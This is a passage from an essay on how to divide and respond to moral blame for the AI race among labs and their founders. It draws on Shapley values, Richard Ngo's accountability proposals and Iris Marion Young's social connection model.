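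People may think of blame as a fixed sum because compensation is one. If a court awards the swimmer's family £200,000, each pound one lifeguard pays reduces what the other owes by a pound. Shapley values are suited to dividing a fixed sum like this. If labs A, B and C had to contribute $900 million to safety research in proportion to their effects, A would pay $500 million and the others $200 million each.

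Other contributors can still affect how much someone is to blame, by changing what that person's act could be expected to do. In some of Armstrong and colleagues' calculations, a fifth team adds much less danger than a second. The founders of a fifth lab may then be less to blame because they took a smaller risk, not because earlier founders already bear most of the blame. The founders of the second lab do not become less to blame when the fifth one opens.

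Blame is harder to divide when each person supplies only part of what does the harm. Two people, unaware of each other, each put half a lethal dose of poison into the same drink. If each thought that half a dose would kill, both attempted murder, and it would be odd to call either of them half a murderer. If each wanted only to make the victim ill, each is to blame for something less than murder, again because of what they intended. People who think that outcomes matter in themselves may still want to know how much of the death each person caused. The answer would depend partly on what the other poisoner happened to do. Sara Bernstein calls this dependence "proportionality luck" in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*.

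In most of these cases, each person can be fully to blame for what they did without being the only one to blame. OpenAI's leaders are responsible for how they launched ChatGPT, and Google's leaders for how they released Bard.

### What blame asks of people

In *What just happened?*, Ngo urges readers to press for a frank public discussion of the past and of what the people who contributed to the AI race should have done instead. He thinks that how willingly and sincerely someone takes part should influence who works for them, funds them and associates with them. Contributors are unlikely to be put on trial, and Ngo does not want a tribunal, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough.

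A useful admission names the act and the mistake. Hinton told a newspaper that part of him regretted his life's work, but others could learn more from Christiano's statement that he had expected methods such as debate to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. Ngo wants people to state beforehand which beliefs a decision depends on, and later to acknowledge if those beliefs turn out to be false or say publicly that their reasons have changed. A founder might have written in 2015, "I am starting this lab because I don't expect Google to respond by cutting corners," and everyone could then have checked whether Google did. Ngo prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because a group statement makes it easy to avoid holding anyone in particular accountable.

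People who helped cause a race also have a stronger reason than others to support restraint, even when they lose something by it. Ngo thinks that integrity sometimes requires giving up money, prestige or power. He gives Christiano and Irving some credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, but not much, because they exchanged one kind of power for another. By this standard, a chief executive's call for everyone to slow down deserves less credit than pausing the company's own training.

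Ngo adds a rule that people making future decisions should assume they are choosing for many more people than themselves. Someone who follows this rule can't justify joining a race by saying that another person would do it anyway, because the rule applies to that person too.

Losing people's trust is different from being punished. A pilot whose eyesight is failing has done nothing wrong, but should not fly. Similarly, someone who sincerely tried to prevent a race but helped start one may deserve little blame, yet we would have good reason not to leave the next such decision to them.

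If people lose trust by admitting mistakes, they may stop admitting them. Ngo's proposal partly avoids this, since he would count openness in a person's favour. But one participant in the discussion of his essay guessed that changing the incentives would be better than relying on self-sacrifice. Funders and employers could help change them by preferring a researcher who has explained a serious mistake to one who has never mentioned any.

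### Who can help now

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) thought that blame is the wrong response to some shared harms. Her main example was sweatshop clothing. One American retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and everyone in the supply chain could blame someone else. Factory owners said they could not raise wages or improve ventilation because competitors would undercut them, much as AI labs say they can't slow down alone.

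Young called the usual approach the liability model. It identifies the people at fault for a past harm, which tends to clear everyone else. In her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they did nothing wrong by ordinary standards and nobody can trace their particular effect. This model is mainly forward-looking because the harm is still going on. It also involves questioning conditions that people take for granted, such as how much companies spend on advertising instead of safe factories.

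In a similar but more specific proposal, Elizabeth Kahn argues that people whose actions add up to a serious harm have a duty to restrain themselves now and a duty to help create institutions that can prevent the harm reliably and fairly. For the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the second duty might mean continuing to press for the tools that an international slowdown would require.

*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises the objection that Young's model plays down guilt. Its example is the American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so chose to continue the war in Iraq. The objection would be serious if Young had wanted to abolish blame, but she thought that factory managers who break the law or hire thugs to beat workers should be punished.

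Her model also fits some participants in the AI race better than others. She designed it for harms that thousands or millions of people cause together, but a few dozen people made most of the decisions that critics of the AI race object to, often in emails that we can now read. We can judge those people in the ordinary way. The model is more useful for investors, junior engineers and paying customers, who keep the race going but could hardly have started it.

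The people most to blame for a race may not be the ones best able to help. Suppose lab A, which prompted the other two to race, has since closed, and B now leads the field. A's founders are the most to blame, and it would be reasonable to ask them for an explanation and some of their money. But only B can slow down the leading project, and B could not excuse itself by saying that A started the race.
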